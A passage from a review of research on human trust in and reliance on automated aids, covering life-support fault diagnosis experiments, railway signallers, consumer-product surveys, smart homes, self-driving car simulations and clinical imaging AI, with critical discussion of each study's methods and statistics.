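- **Looking but not seeing.** The person opens the contrary evidence and does not process it.

Only discounting is a misjudgement about which source to believe. Incomplete checking and looking without seeing are failures of attention, and they account for nearly all the errors in the second experiment. The word "bias" can therefore refer to different kinds of error. An operator who discounts a reading has decided that the aid is more credible, while one who looks without seeing never compares the two. Requiring operators to open every relevant reading before they confirm would catch incomplete checks, but it would not have helped the 11 people in the first experiment who had already opened them all.

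The evidence for looking without seeing is good but not conclusive. The three people who remembered a normal nitrogen flow may have filled in the memory from the diagnosis they had just accepted, which implied a normal flow. The unchanged pace in the first experiment also suggests looking without seeing, and it does not depend on memory. Also, only 4 of the 77 people who caught the mistake had trouble recalling their readings, so poor recall was rare among people who had been paying attention.

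### Trust after a first failure

In the second experiment, participants also rated their trust in the aid between blocks, on a ten-point scale. The experimenters placed this question among 17 others to avoid drawing attention to it. There were four groups of 22 participants. Two groups saw the aid give 5 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end, and the other two saw it give 20. One group in each pair had also seen the aid fail once at the beginning.

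Among those who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no early failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks. The failure at the end then lowered it to slightly below its starting level. In the group that saw an early failure, trust fell sharply at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. A second failure at the end lowered it again, though by less than the first. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it takes about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. This figure is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after 15.

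People who had seen the early failure carried out 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, and this difference lasted for the whole session. Their checking stayed thorough even as their stated trust slowly rose again, so anyone judging by their trust ratings in the last block would have underestimated how carefully they were supervising the aid.

The early failure seems to have protected them. Across the groups with 5 and with 20 correct diagnoses, 2 of the 44 people who had already seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Everyone in the study had heard that the aid could be wrong, so the experience apparently made the difference, not the information. Manzey and colleagues suggest that trainers should let operators experience failures on purpose.

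Manzey and colleagues explain the results with two feedback loops. In one, each correct diagnosis raises trust, people check less, nothing bad happens, and so they check even less. In the other, a failure lowers trust and makes people check more. The second loop fits the data well, but the first fits only the ratings, because checking did not decline significantly from block to block and a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept a wrong one. Among those with no early failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 3 of 22 after 20. With numbers this small the fall may be chance, but growing complacency should have produced a rise. Two hours may be too short for complacency to grow.

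The same figures also show that error rates are unstable in groups of this size. In the first experiment, 5 of 14 people followed the executing aid's wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. In the second, 3 of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis from the same kind of aid after 20 correct ones. The two groups were in much the same position, yet their error rates differ by 22 percentage points, more than the largest difference between stages in the first experiment. Two earlier experiments with this kind of task, which Manzey and colleagues review, found rates of 21% and 75%.

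Everyone in the second experiment used the executing aid, so the experiment cannot show whether trust falls further when a later-stage aid fails. It does show that a trust rating depends heavily on when it is taken. An experimenter who asks about trust only once, just after a planted failure, will get a lower rating than one who asks just before it, and could easily mistake the difference for an effect of the automation's stage.

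### When users of the most automated aid checked more

An earlier experiment with an older version of the same life-support task had suggested the opposite. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, compared a computerised guide to finding faults, an aid that gave a diagnosis and advised on the recovery, and an aid that also carried out the recovery. In 10% of trials the support failed completely and participants had to find the fault themselves. Those used to the advising aid slowed down more than those used to the executing one. Records of what participants had looked at suggested that this was because people whose aid carried out the recovery spent some of their spare time studying the fault while the aid was working properly.

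Lorenz and colleagues concluded that a high level of automation does not necessarily leave people with a poor understanding of the situation, and that freeing them from manual work may even help, provided the display makes information easy to sample. This argument is reasonable and contradicts the common assumption that operators who do less also know less about the situation.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of handing over the action. According to Manzey and colleagues, the most automated aid gave the participant a fixed interval to veto the recovery, then went ahead. This is level 6 on the ten-level list, whereas their own executing aid was at level 5 and waited for approval. When an aid waits for approval, the oxygen keeps drifting until the person confirms, so checking the readings first delays the recovery. With a fixed veto period, the recovery starts at the same time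 whether or not the person checks, so checking during the interval loses no time. People with the advising aid had no such interval and still had to carry out the recovery themselves. Manzey and colleagues add that strong practice effects make the results even harder to interpret.

If time pressure does explain the result, designers might encourage people to check an automatic action by adding a short compulsory delay before it. No one can tell from these two experiments whether time pressure is the cause, because the aids also failed in different ways. The earlier aid failed by giving no help, which slows an operator but does not mislead her, while the later one gave a wrong answer. An operator who has kept up her understanding of faults will recover quickly from missing help but may still accept a plausible wrong diagnosis.

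In a larger and more recent experiment, people with less automation responded faster when it failed. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic, 102 with each of two aids. The less automated aid highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close. The more automated aid identified the real conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. Both aids handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students with the less automated aid resolved the missed conflicts faster, probably because they had already been judging distances. This agrees with the general pattern Onnasch and colleagues found when they pooled earlier experiments.

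Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students to rate their trust every three minutes. Students resolved more of the missed conflicts after periods in which their trust was higher than their own average, regardless of the type of aid. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that rising trust made people slower to step in. These outcomes are different, since a person can resolve more conflicts and still take longer over each, but together they give little support to the idea that rising trust reliably indicates poor supervision.

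### Railway signallers and a system they know well

Railway signallers may work with the same automation for years, whereas students in a laboratory have only a few hours to form an opinion of an aid. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 signallers in four British signalling centres, all with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. This system reads the timetable, sets the route for each train and decides which train goes first when some are late. It carries out its decisions without needing approval and does not show which route it is about to set. A signaller can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track, or set a route manually before the system does.

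A researcher sat with the signallers for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. On average, they spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. They spent the rest mainly on planning and communication. Signallers differed widely, spending between 1% and 19% of the time intervening. One chose not to use the automation at all.

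Afterwards each man rated 19 statements about the system. Overall trust was neutral, and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. They all agreed that it performed well under normal conditions but strongly disagreed that it did when services were disrupted. Most thought it less competent than themselves. Yet nearly all of them left it running, which one would hardly expect from the overall trust rating alone. They seem to have trusted it in some situations and handled others themselves, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See describe.

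To see whether trust and behaviour were related, Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who intervened a lot with those who intervened little, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened little were more likely to say that they trusted the system. They also agreed more that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, that it gave information about its intentions, and that they could rely on it. The two groups did not differ in how they rated its competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding matters more for trust in real safety-critical systems than reliability or competence, the factors that laboratory studies usually find most important. In Lee and See's terms, the signallers' trust would rest more on process than on performance.

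That conclusion goes further than the data. The study compared the ratings of eight signallers who intervened little with those of five who intervened much. It did not test what causes trust, or which beliefs best predict a signaller's overall trust rating. A belief that everyone shares cannot produce a difference between the groups, however important it is. All the signallers agreed that the system worked well under normal conditions, which is mostly when the researcher watched them. The system's competence may therefore be why they left it on, while their understanding of it may explain some of the variation in how they used it.

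Balfe and colleagues also made 57 comparisons, testing 19 statements against three kinds of activity. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant by chance alone. They found nine, seven of them for interventions, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But a signaller who likes the system may rate it favourably on several statements at once, which would make the seven differences closer to one finding than to seven. Time spent monitoring, which one would expect to rise as trust falls, was not related to any of the ratings.

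Observation records what experienced people do with real trains but, as Balfe and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show why they do it. A signaller who sets a route before the automation does may distrust it, know exactly which situations it handles badly, or just enjoy setting routes. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who leave the system alone may come to understand it better by watching it. Posture is a poor guide to attention because the researcher could see that a man was leaning back with his hands behind his head, but not whether he was following the screen. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when everything was running smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other, for no reason anyone could identify.

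All 21 signallers used the same late-stage automation, so the study cannot show whether they would have trusted it more or less if it had only recommended routes. It also does not show whether their trust was well calibrated. Balfe and colleagues count interventions as disuse of the automation, but an intervention is disuse only if the system would have done at least as well on its own. Checking this would require working out which trains would have been late if the signallers had not intervened.

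## Trust ratings for consumer products, home assistants and cars

The owner of a new insulin pump, or of a car that brakes by itself, may have only a manual and a short demonstration to learn from, whereas pilots and signallers train for years on the equipment they supervise. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues asked whether people with so little training trust information and decision automation differently. They compared products from consumer electronics, banking, transport and health.

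Three groups completed the online survey. They were cadets at the US Military Academy and civilian undergraduates, both around 19 years old, and adults with an average age of about 70. Judging by the statistics, the analysis included 51 of the 53 cadets, all 59 students and all 36 older adults, which adds up to the stated total of 146.

### Sixteen stories about everyday products

Each participant read 16 short stories, one for every combination of domain, stage and reliability. In one, Jean receives a pacemaker that adjusts her heart rate to her activity, and six months later she has had no problems. In another, a rancher named Jack relies on a weather radio to tell him when to bring in his horses. The radio should warn him of storms within 15 miles, but it sounds the alarm for a storm more than 500 miles away. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the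 character should trust the technology.

| Domain | Information automation | Decision automation |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | Spell checker, weather radio | Digital video recorder, auto-correct |
| Banking | Online account balance, cash machine | Automatic bill payment, automatic transfers to savings |
| Transport | Blind-spot alert, speed-limit alert | Automatic braking, satellite navigation |
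| Health | Blood-pressure cuff, blood glucose meter | Pacemaker, insulin pump |

"Decision automation" covers both later stages here. Satellite navigation recommends a route, while a pacemaker acts without asking anyone.

Across all participants, trust averaged 5.1 for information automation and 4.3 for decision automation.

| Group | Information | Decision | Reliable products | Unreliable products |
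|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 5.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Students | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Only the cadets clearly trusted information automation more than decision automation. They trusted decision automation less in all four domains, and the gap was widest in health, where they gave information products 6.2 and decision products 2.7. Without the cadets, the overall averages would be about 4.7 for information and 4.8 for decisions. Students trusted the two stages about equally in every domain. Older adults did too in consumer electronics, transport and health, but Pak and colleagues report that they trusted decision automation more in banking.

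They report more trust in the later stage only for this combination, and they suggest that older people may welcome help that lets them keep managing their own money. But the averages they print imply the opposite. Older adults' trust in banking products averaged 4.0 overall and 4.5 for information automation. Since each person rated two banking products at each stage, decision automation must have averaged about 3.5. Either one of these figures is a misprint or the stated direction is wrong.

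Civilians' trust depended much more on the product's domain than on the stage of automation. Older adults rated their trust in transport products at 6.3 and in health products at 3.8, and students also trusted health and banking products about a point less than the others. The effect of stage also varied with reliability, and the interaction among all four factors was statistically significant. Pak and colleagues judged these effects too small to pursue and gave no averages for them, so their results do not show whether unreliability reduces trust more in decision automation than in information automation.

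### What the cadets' ratings may mean

Pak and colleagues attribute the cadets' distrust of decision automation to military culture, because cadets may have encountered automation in combat training, where a machine's wrong decision could have grave consequences. But they also use military culture to explain why cadets trusted unreliable products as much as reliable ones, because soldiers learn to trust authority and may treat automation as a teammate. It is hard to see why the same culture would make people both overlook a machine's failures and distrust its decisions. The survey didn't measure culture, and cadets and students had almost identical scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation.

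The cadets' ratings are also odd because they reverse the students' pattern. Students rated reliable products 2.1 points above unreliable ones but did not distinguish the stages, while cadets rated information automation 2.3 points above decision automation but did not distinguish products by reliability. Swapping the stage and reliability labels in one group's data would produce much the same result. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but it lists the pacemaker as unreliable and the weather radio as reliable, the reverse of the stories it quotes. The finding needs to be replicated before designers rely on it.

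Even if the cadets' ratings are sound, they may reflect more than the stage of automation, because every story featured a different product. In the health stories, two of the devices took measurements and two acted on the body. A patient can recheck a strange reading from a glucose meter, but a wrong dose from an insulin pump is already in her blood, and the cadets may have been responding to that danger.

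The result also contradicts Pak and colleagues' prediction that people would trust decision automation more. They cited the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues, but Du and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence of lower trust in more autonomous systems. Ericka Rovira is an author of both the experiment and the survey, so her group's reading deserves at least as much weight as Du and colleagues' reading. The experiment can't support either direction until someone checks its trust ratings.

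### Why losing control might lower trust

The usual argument for lower trust in later stages is that a person who makes the final decision can correct the machine's mistake before it does harm. When the machine acts by itself, she loses that chance, feels more exposed to its errors, and so trusts it less. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues trace this prediction to a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir and cite two driving studies that support it. In one, people reported less trust in cruise control that could follow the car ahead than in cruise control that could not. In the other, by Verberne and colleagues, people trusted a system that gave them driving instructions more than one that could take over the car.

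*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) cites the experiment by Verberne and colleagues for a different comparison, in which people trusted a system that acted and kept them informed more than one that acted without informing them. Lower trust that seems to come from losing control may therefore come partly from losing information.

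The same mistake does more harm once the machine has acted, especially if the user finds out late. Halvachi and colleagues give the example of a user whose software agent wrongly chooses ten cheeseburgers for the guests at an important work lunch. If the agent only suggests the menu, she rejects it within ten seconds and loses nothing. If it places the order and informs her, she loses two minutes and $50 but can still arrange something better. If it orders without informing her, she may not find out until the food arrives, when it is too late to save the meeting or her reputation.

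A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the share of the agent's choices that are wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that the user catches when it asks first, *L* the loss from a mistake that goes through, and *h* the cost of checking one choice. The average cost per choice is then

- agent acts alone = *eL*
- agent asks first = *e*(1 − *c*)*L* + *h*

Asking first is cheaper when *ecL* is greater than *h*. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 10% of lunch orders are wrong, a wrong order costs $50 and the user catches 90% of the mistakes. Mistakes cost her $5 per order if the agent acts alone and 50 cents if it asks first, so asking saves her $4.50 before counting the time she spends checking. If only 1% of orders are wrong, that saving shrinks to 45 cents. If the agent never errs, asking for her approval only inconveniences her.

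People also catch fewer mistakes than designers might hope. If they catch them at the rate found for the executing aid in the control-room experiment (9 in 14), the saving at a 10% error rate falls from $4.50 to about $3.20.

Users may be well calibrated when they trust an agent that acts on its own less than an equally reliable one that asks first, provided that the agents make mistakes and the users check the suggestions.

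### A smart home that overrules its owner

Halvachi and colleagues tested the argument with a simulated smart home. Participants moved around a virtual living room in a web browser and used a simulated phone to switch on the lamp, the television and other devices. Each person experienced one of four levels of automation in two short scenarios, then answered a 12-item trust questionnaire and questions about acceptance.

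| What the home did | Average trust score | Average acceptance score |
|---|---|---|
| Only carried out commands | 6.71 | 3.93 |
| Gave information or suggestions | 5.12 | 3.75 |
| Proposed actions and waited for approval | 6.35 | 4.43 |
| Acted without asking or informing | 5.83 | 3.89 |

The experimenters also varied how often the home intervened and how strongly it conflicted with the user. In a strong conflict, the user turned on the lights and the home turned them off to save energy. In a weak one, the user turned off the lights to take a nap and the home raised the blinds. Some participants had at most one weak conflict, while others had several conflicts.

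The researchers collected 324 responses and removed those that were hurried, inconsistent or otherwise suspect. Judging by the statistics, 128 remained, an average of eight for each of the 16 combinations. The participants were mostly young men with plenty of computer experience.

Frequent conflict lowered average trust from 6.30 to 5.70. How often the home intervened did not significantly affect trust. When conflicts were rare, participants trusted the home that acted alone about as much as the one that only carried out commands, but when conflicts were frequent they trusted it less. Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflicts damage trust more at higher levels of automation, and they recommend that a home hand back control when it is likely to make mistakes.

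The comparison most relevant to control gives less support. Trust in the home that acted alone was not significantly lower than trust in the one that waited for approval, whether conflicts were rare or frequent. Participants had the least trust in the home that only gave information or suggestions, even though it took no control from them. Its reminders may have been irritating, since in one version a warning about energy use appeared every 30 seconds. But if irritation were the main reason, trust should have been lower when the home intervened more often, and the experiment found no reliable evidence of that.

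It is also unclear what a conflict meant in a home that only carried out commands. Halvachi and colleagues define a conflict as an automatic action that contradicts what the user has just done or asked for, but such a home should take no automatic actions. The instructions warned everyone that the home might ignore some commands, so the conflicts at this level may have been ignored commands. If so, participants were rating ignored commands at this level and unwanted automatic actions at another.

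Acceptance, which covered usefulness, willingness to buy and sense of control, was highest for the home that proposed actions and waited. People may like a home to help with decisions without wanting it to act alone. People who trusted the home more also tended to accept it more (a correlation of 0.57), but the two scores ranked the four homes differently.

### Explanation and approval in an automated car

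Asking people to approve a machine's action also tells them what it is about to do, so a test of whether approval itself matters has to compare it with advance notice alone. Du and colleagues compared the two with 32 people in a driving simulator built around a real car. The simulated car drove itself, and participants could not take the wheel. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each, such as a police car approaching from behind.

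In one drive, the car gave no explanations. In another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, with a message such as "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." In a third, it explained each action within a second afterwards. In a fourth, it described the situation beforehand and asked for approval, which the participant gave or refused aloud. If the participant refused, the car did not act.

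The silent car and the one that explained itself beforehand both acted without permission, so they differed only in the explanation. Participants rated their trust higher when they heard the explanation first. Explanations after the action did not raise trust, and the two explained drives together did not score reliably above the silent one. The effect therefore depended on the timing of the explanation. A driver who hears the reason for a sudden stop before it happens has time to prepare.

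Comparing the car that explained its actions in advance with the car that asked for approval isolates the effect of control. Participants reported less trust in the car that asked for approval, the opposite of what Du and colleagues had predicted. They also liked it less and rated it as less intelligent. A car that asks whether to pull over for the police may seem unable to work out the answer by itself.

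This comparison is also imperfect, because the drives contained different events. Only the car that asked for approval met unclear lane markings, and its question, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", drew attention to a weakness. The car also behaved reasonably at every event, so participants had no bad decisions to refuse. In the lunch calculation, this means *e* was zero, and participants had the trouble of approving without any benefit. Asking for approval might well raise trust in a car that sometimes chose badly.

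At the end, participants also ranked the four drives by trust, and these rankings correlated only weakly with their ratings (0.20 in magnitude). They ranked the drives with an advance explanation and with a request for approval about equally, both above the other two. They were ranking how much they had trusted the car "based on how it provided information", and this wording may have led them to think about information and ignore control. Both of the top-ranked cars had informed them before acting.

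Neither the smart home results nor the simulated car results therefore show that people trust a machine more when it asks for approval than when it acts alone. The smart home results do give some evidence that people lose trust in a machine that acts alone if it keeps doing things they don't want. Losing control seems to matter mainly when the machine makes mistakes that the person could otherwise have prevented.

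### Trust after real use

Participants in these studies did not live with the products they rated. Those who read a story about a pacemaker had to judge it from a few sentences and their existing beliefs about pacemakers. They also rated whether a fictional character, Jean, *should* trust her pacemaker. A student may think she should and still be afraid of having one, so the question is closer to measuring whether participants think the device deserves trust than whether they would trust it themselves.

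Simulations give people something to react to, but only briefly and at no real risk. Halvachi and colleagues say they measured short-term trust, and they do not claim that their results hold outside the simulation. An owner whose lights go off while she is carrying a hot pan may react more strongly than someone watching it happen on a screen. She may also learn within a week which situations the system handles badly and stop being bothered by them, much as the railway signallers seem to have done with automatic route setting.

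Behaviour might reveal trust better than ratings do, but it needs careful interpretation. Petkac and colleagues analysed videos of 25 people in a simulated automated car that behaved identically for everyone. The experimenters told one group to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, and the other that the car would handle everything but might ask them to take over. The two groups gave similar trust ratings after eight near-collisions. People in the first group held their hands higher on the wheel, which Petkac and colleagues interpret as lower trust that the questionnaires missed.

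But these people were told to hold the wheel, so their hand position may show only that they followed instructions. In the other group, people with less distrust of the car held their hands higher, even though higher hands are supposed to indicate more distrust. The ratings are more informative, and they suggest that changing how much responsibility a person has for the same machine may not change their stated trust much, although 25 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

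Studies on real roads also capture the quality of the particular product. In *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure*, Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd (2020) had volunteers drive five cars that could all control both speed and steering. Drivers agreed more strongly that the automation improved the experience in one of the cars than in others. They were rating the experience, not their trust, but the result shows that a label such as "automated steering" conveys little. One system may brake smoothly while another brakes late and hard, and people can't feel that difference in a written scenario.

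Even a survey of long-term owners would be biased, because people who distrust automatic bill payment don't sign up for it, and people who dislike lane-keeping turn it off. The remaining users of a product that acts on its own may therefore trust it a great deal, even if most people who tried it did not. A manufacturer could avoid this bias by randomly giving new customers either a device that acts on its own or the same device set to ask first, then surveying all of them after a few months, including those who had switched the device off.

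## Imaging aids that mark, score or diagnose: which do clinicians trust more?

An imaging aid can mark a suspicious area on a scan, give a probability of cancer, name a disease, or explain its diagnosis. Several research groups have given the same clinicians more than one of these outputs and compared the results. But most of these groups wanted to know whether more detail helps, and adding detail does not necessarily move an aid to a later stage of automation.

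### Where each output belongs

Aids that mark a scan or estimate the probability of cancer belong to the analysis stage. An aid that searches an archive for similar images with known diagnoses belongs to the acquisition stage, because it gives clinicians material to interpret themselves.

A suggested diagnosis is harder to place, because it can be analysis for one user and nearly a recommendation for another. In the four-stage model it is analysis, like the fault diagnoses in the control-room experiments, since it describes the patient's condition and not what to do about it. But a radiologist's work often ends with her report, so for her the diagnosis is the decision. Software that displays "malignant tumour" has done most of her job, while the surgeon who reads those words still has to choose between operating and waiting.

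Explanations, such as a heat map of the areas that most influenced a diagnosis, don't belong to any stage of automation, because they don't take over any of the clinician's work. They show her how the machine works, which gives her what Lee and See call the process basis for trust. A box showing a location is a mark that directs her attention when it appears alone, but next to a diagnosis it mainly explains what the diagnosis is based on.

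### A diagnosis with more and more detail

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. Seventeen were radiologists, five were oncologists, and the other six had related jobs such as breast surgery. About 65% of the 28 had already used AI to help diagnose breast cancer.

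The clinicians worked online through five rounds of ten images. They had no aid in the first round. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis. The third added a probability for each of the three classes, and the fourth added the estimated location of any tumour. In the fifth, that location was divided into high-confidence and low-confidence estimates. The AI had been right 81% of the time in tests. After each image in the aided rounds, the clinicians rated how much they agreed with the AI and how much they trusted it, and entered their own diagnosis if they disagreed.

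The averages below follow from the researchers' statistical model, which compares each fuller version with the bare diagnosis.

| What the clinician saw | Trust | Agreement | Ease of understanding | Correct diagnoses | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 3.03 | 3.22 | 3.18 | 73.6% | – |
| Probabilities added | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.89 | 74.1% | +21% |
| Location added | 3.09 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 66.3% | +3% |
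| Confidence in location added | 2.89 | 3.08 | 2.72 | 66.8% | +55% |

Clinicians' trust hardly changed when the AI gave more than a bare diagnosis. None of the fuller versions differed reliably from it, although trust was slightly lower for the most detailed one. Clinicians also found that version harder to understand, agreed with it less and took longer over it. Accuracy fell by about seven percentage points once the AI showed a location. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest of the four versions was the best.

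They made 18 such comparisons across the six measures and found seven significant differences, when chance alone would produce about one. So something changed between rounds, but the amount of detail may not have been the cause. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, and people may have been tired by the last round. The paper also does not describe the sets of images as equally difficult. With ten images in a round, a fall of seven points is less than one extra mistake per clinician. A single wrong AI answer that most people accepted would be enough to produce it. That explanation fits the agreement ratings, which were no lower when the location first appeared.

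Clinicians diagnosed more accurately with any version of the aid than without it. This comparison slightly favours the aid, because the researchers counted the AI's diagnosis as a clinician's own whenever that clinician's agreement with it was even slightly above neutral.

The trust ratings also need care because they were close to a second measure of agreement. The clinicians rated trust and agreement with two sliders for the same image, and someone who has just marked a diagnosis as wrong is unlikely to say they trust it. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.25 in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, whose participants rated their trust only once, at the end. The clinicians' trust ratings were 0.75 to 0.94 points higher than before the experiment, but the earlier question was about AI in radiology and oncology generally. Women reported less familiarity with AI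 than men but trusted this system no less.

All four versions gave a diagnosis, even when they also showed a location or a set of probabilities, so the experiment varied the explanation and not the stage of automation. Comparing stages would have required a round that only marked the suspicious area. In the icing experiment, pilots with a command display may have done badly because it left out the diagnosis behind the command. If people also distrusted a machine's conclusions because evidence was missing, supplying the evidence should have raised trust in the imaging experiment, but it did not.

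### Sonographers and the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of explaining it. Nine sonographers and one doctor in obstetric training estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

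They judged 65 images in each of three rounds, held at least a day apart. In the first they worked alone. In the second they saw a model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks. In the third they saw the same estimate with an explanation, which paired regions of the new image with similar-looking regions of images the model had learned from. The explanation is roughly that this fetus is 30 weeks old because it looks like another 30-week fetus.

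| | Alone | With the estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

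The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the machine:

weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − machine's answer).

If a sonographer first says 200 days, sees an estimate of 220 and settles on 213, she has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the estimate, a weight of 0.65. A weight of 0 means she ignored the estimate, and 1 means she adopted it.

The estimate clearly changed people's answers. Their average error fell by a third, and they landed in the model's range twice as often as they had without it. The explanation then changed very little on average. Error, agreement, weight of advice and trust ratings did not differ reliably between the second and third rounds, although both trust questions moved towards less trust. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a large change. People became slightly more confident in their own answers,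 but this may be because they were doing the task for the third time.

Individual participants differed widely from these averages. One participant's answers fell within the model's range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another's dropped from 97% to 69%. Two participants agreed with the model every time in both rounds, and one agreed 29% of the time in the first round and 37% in the second. With explanations, six participants' errors shrank, by up to 7.1 days, and four participants' errors grew, by up to 4.6 days.

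Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between rated helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that people could tell whether the explanations were helping them. A simpler reason may be that the model's average error was 9.4 days, far below the group's unaided average, so participants who moved closer to its estimates would usually improve whatever they thought of its explanations. The participant whose agreement with the model doubled cut their error by 7.1 days. The participant whose agreement fell to 69% did 4.4 days worse, and wrote of the explanations, "They made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Agreement does not explain every result, because the participant whose agreement rose only from 29% to 37% also improved by 7.1 days.

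On this view, the explanations served as evidence about the model, which participants interpreted differently. One participant liked seeing which area the model had used and said it raised her trust. Another could not see why a box around the back of the skull in one image should correspond to the front of the skull in another. A third thought that proof of the model's accuracy was all the explanation she needed. Her view was reasonable, since copying the model's estimate every time would have given an average error of 9.4 days, compared with the group's 14.3 days with explanations.

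The researchers also measured how often people relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they moved towards a model estimate that was closer to the truth than their own first answer, or did not move towards one that was further away. Responses were appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again not a reliable difference. In the third round, people failed to use a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. The measure is generous in that it counts even a one-day move towards a better estimate as appropriate. But it also counts a sonographer as over-relying whenever the model she follows is wrong, which is harsh if the model is usually right and following it is sensible.

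The software made the participants more accurate, but their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 by the end of the study.

Nothing the researchers knew about a participant before the third round, including age, experience and earlier opinions of AI, predicted whether explanations would help, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest predictor. In *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) designed a chest X-ray aid with 13 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. They found that the functions, thresholds and explanations a radiologist could use depended on her expertise, the type of clinic, the patient and the situation. If they are right, there may be no single output that clinicians trust most, even within one hospital.

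### One network shown in three ways

Neither of these experiments changed the kind of answer on the screen. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, did exactly that while keeping the software the same. They trained one neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant and four benign. Then 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, diagnosed batches of images, first alone and then with the network's output in one of three forms:

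- a probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses

The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The other kind of probability and the similar images did not raise it. People took about 5 seconds to answer with either kind of probability but 16.5 seconds with the similar images, and they opened fewer of those images the longer they worked.

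The single percentage probably failed because it left out what the task required. It amounts to a sum:

P(malignant) = P(melanoma) + P(basal cell carcinoma) + P(actinic keratosis or early carcinoma).

If the three probabilities are 50%, 24% and 10%, the reader sees only their sum, 84%. This tells her that the lesion is probably dangerous but not which of the three diseases is most likely, and the researchers had asked her to name one. Tschandl and colleagues point out that the same figure might work well for a simpler choice, such as whether to take a biopsy. Networks have improved since 2020, but summing a better network's probabilities would still hide the probability of each disease.

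This experiment compares two stages, though the researchers did not describe it that way. Showing similar images is acquisition, and giving probabilities is analysis. Readers used the probabilities more readily and gave up on the similar images, which suggests that people may rely less on an early-stage aid because it leaves them more to do. The evidence is about reliance, not stated trust, since a dermatologist might think highly of an image archive and still not want to study a page of thumbnails for every mole.

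The seven probabilities also had an advantage over a bare diagnosis, which would have shown readers that the network's answer differed from theirs but not by how much. Readers who kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's top-ranked one had usually seen their own choice ranked second or third. Readers changed their minds more often when the top-ranked diagnosis had a much higher probability than theirs. A short list may have had the same advantage over a single recommendation in the battlefield experiment by Rovira and colleagues.

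An analysis-stage output can also change what doctors do. In a separate test, dermatologists reviewed cases they had once managed in person, without knowing that the patients had been theirs. When they saw the network's seven probabilities beside the image, but no recommendation, they switched from cutting out a lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions.

How much readers relied on the output depended heavily on their skill and confidence. The least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing it, and experts changed 14.7%. Confident experts gained nothing from the aid, while unsure experts gained about 13 points. When Tschandl and colleagues deliberately made the output wrong, readers at every level of experience did worse, including experts.

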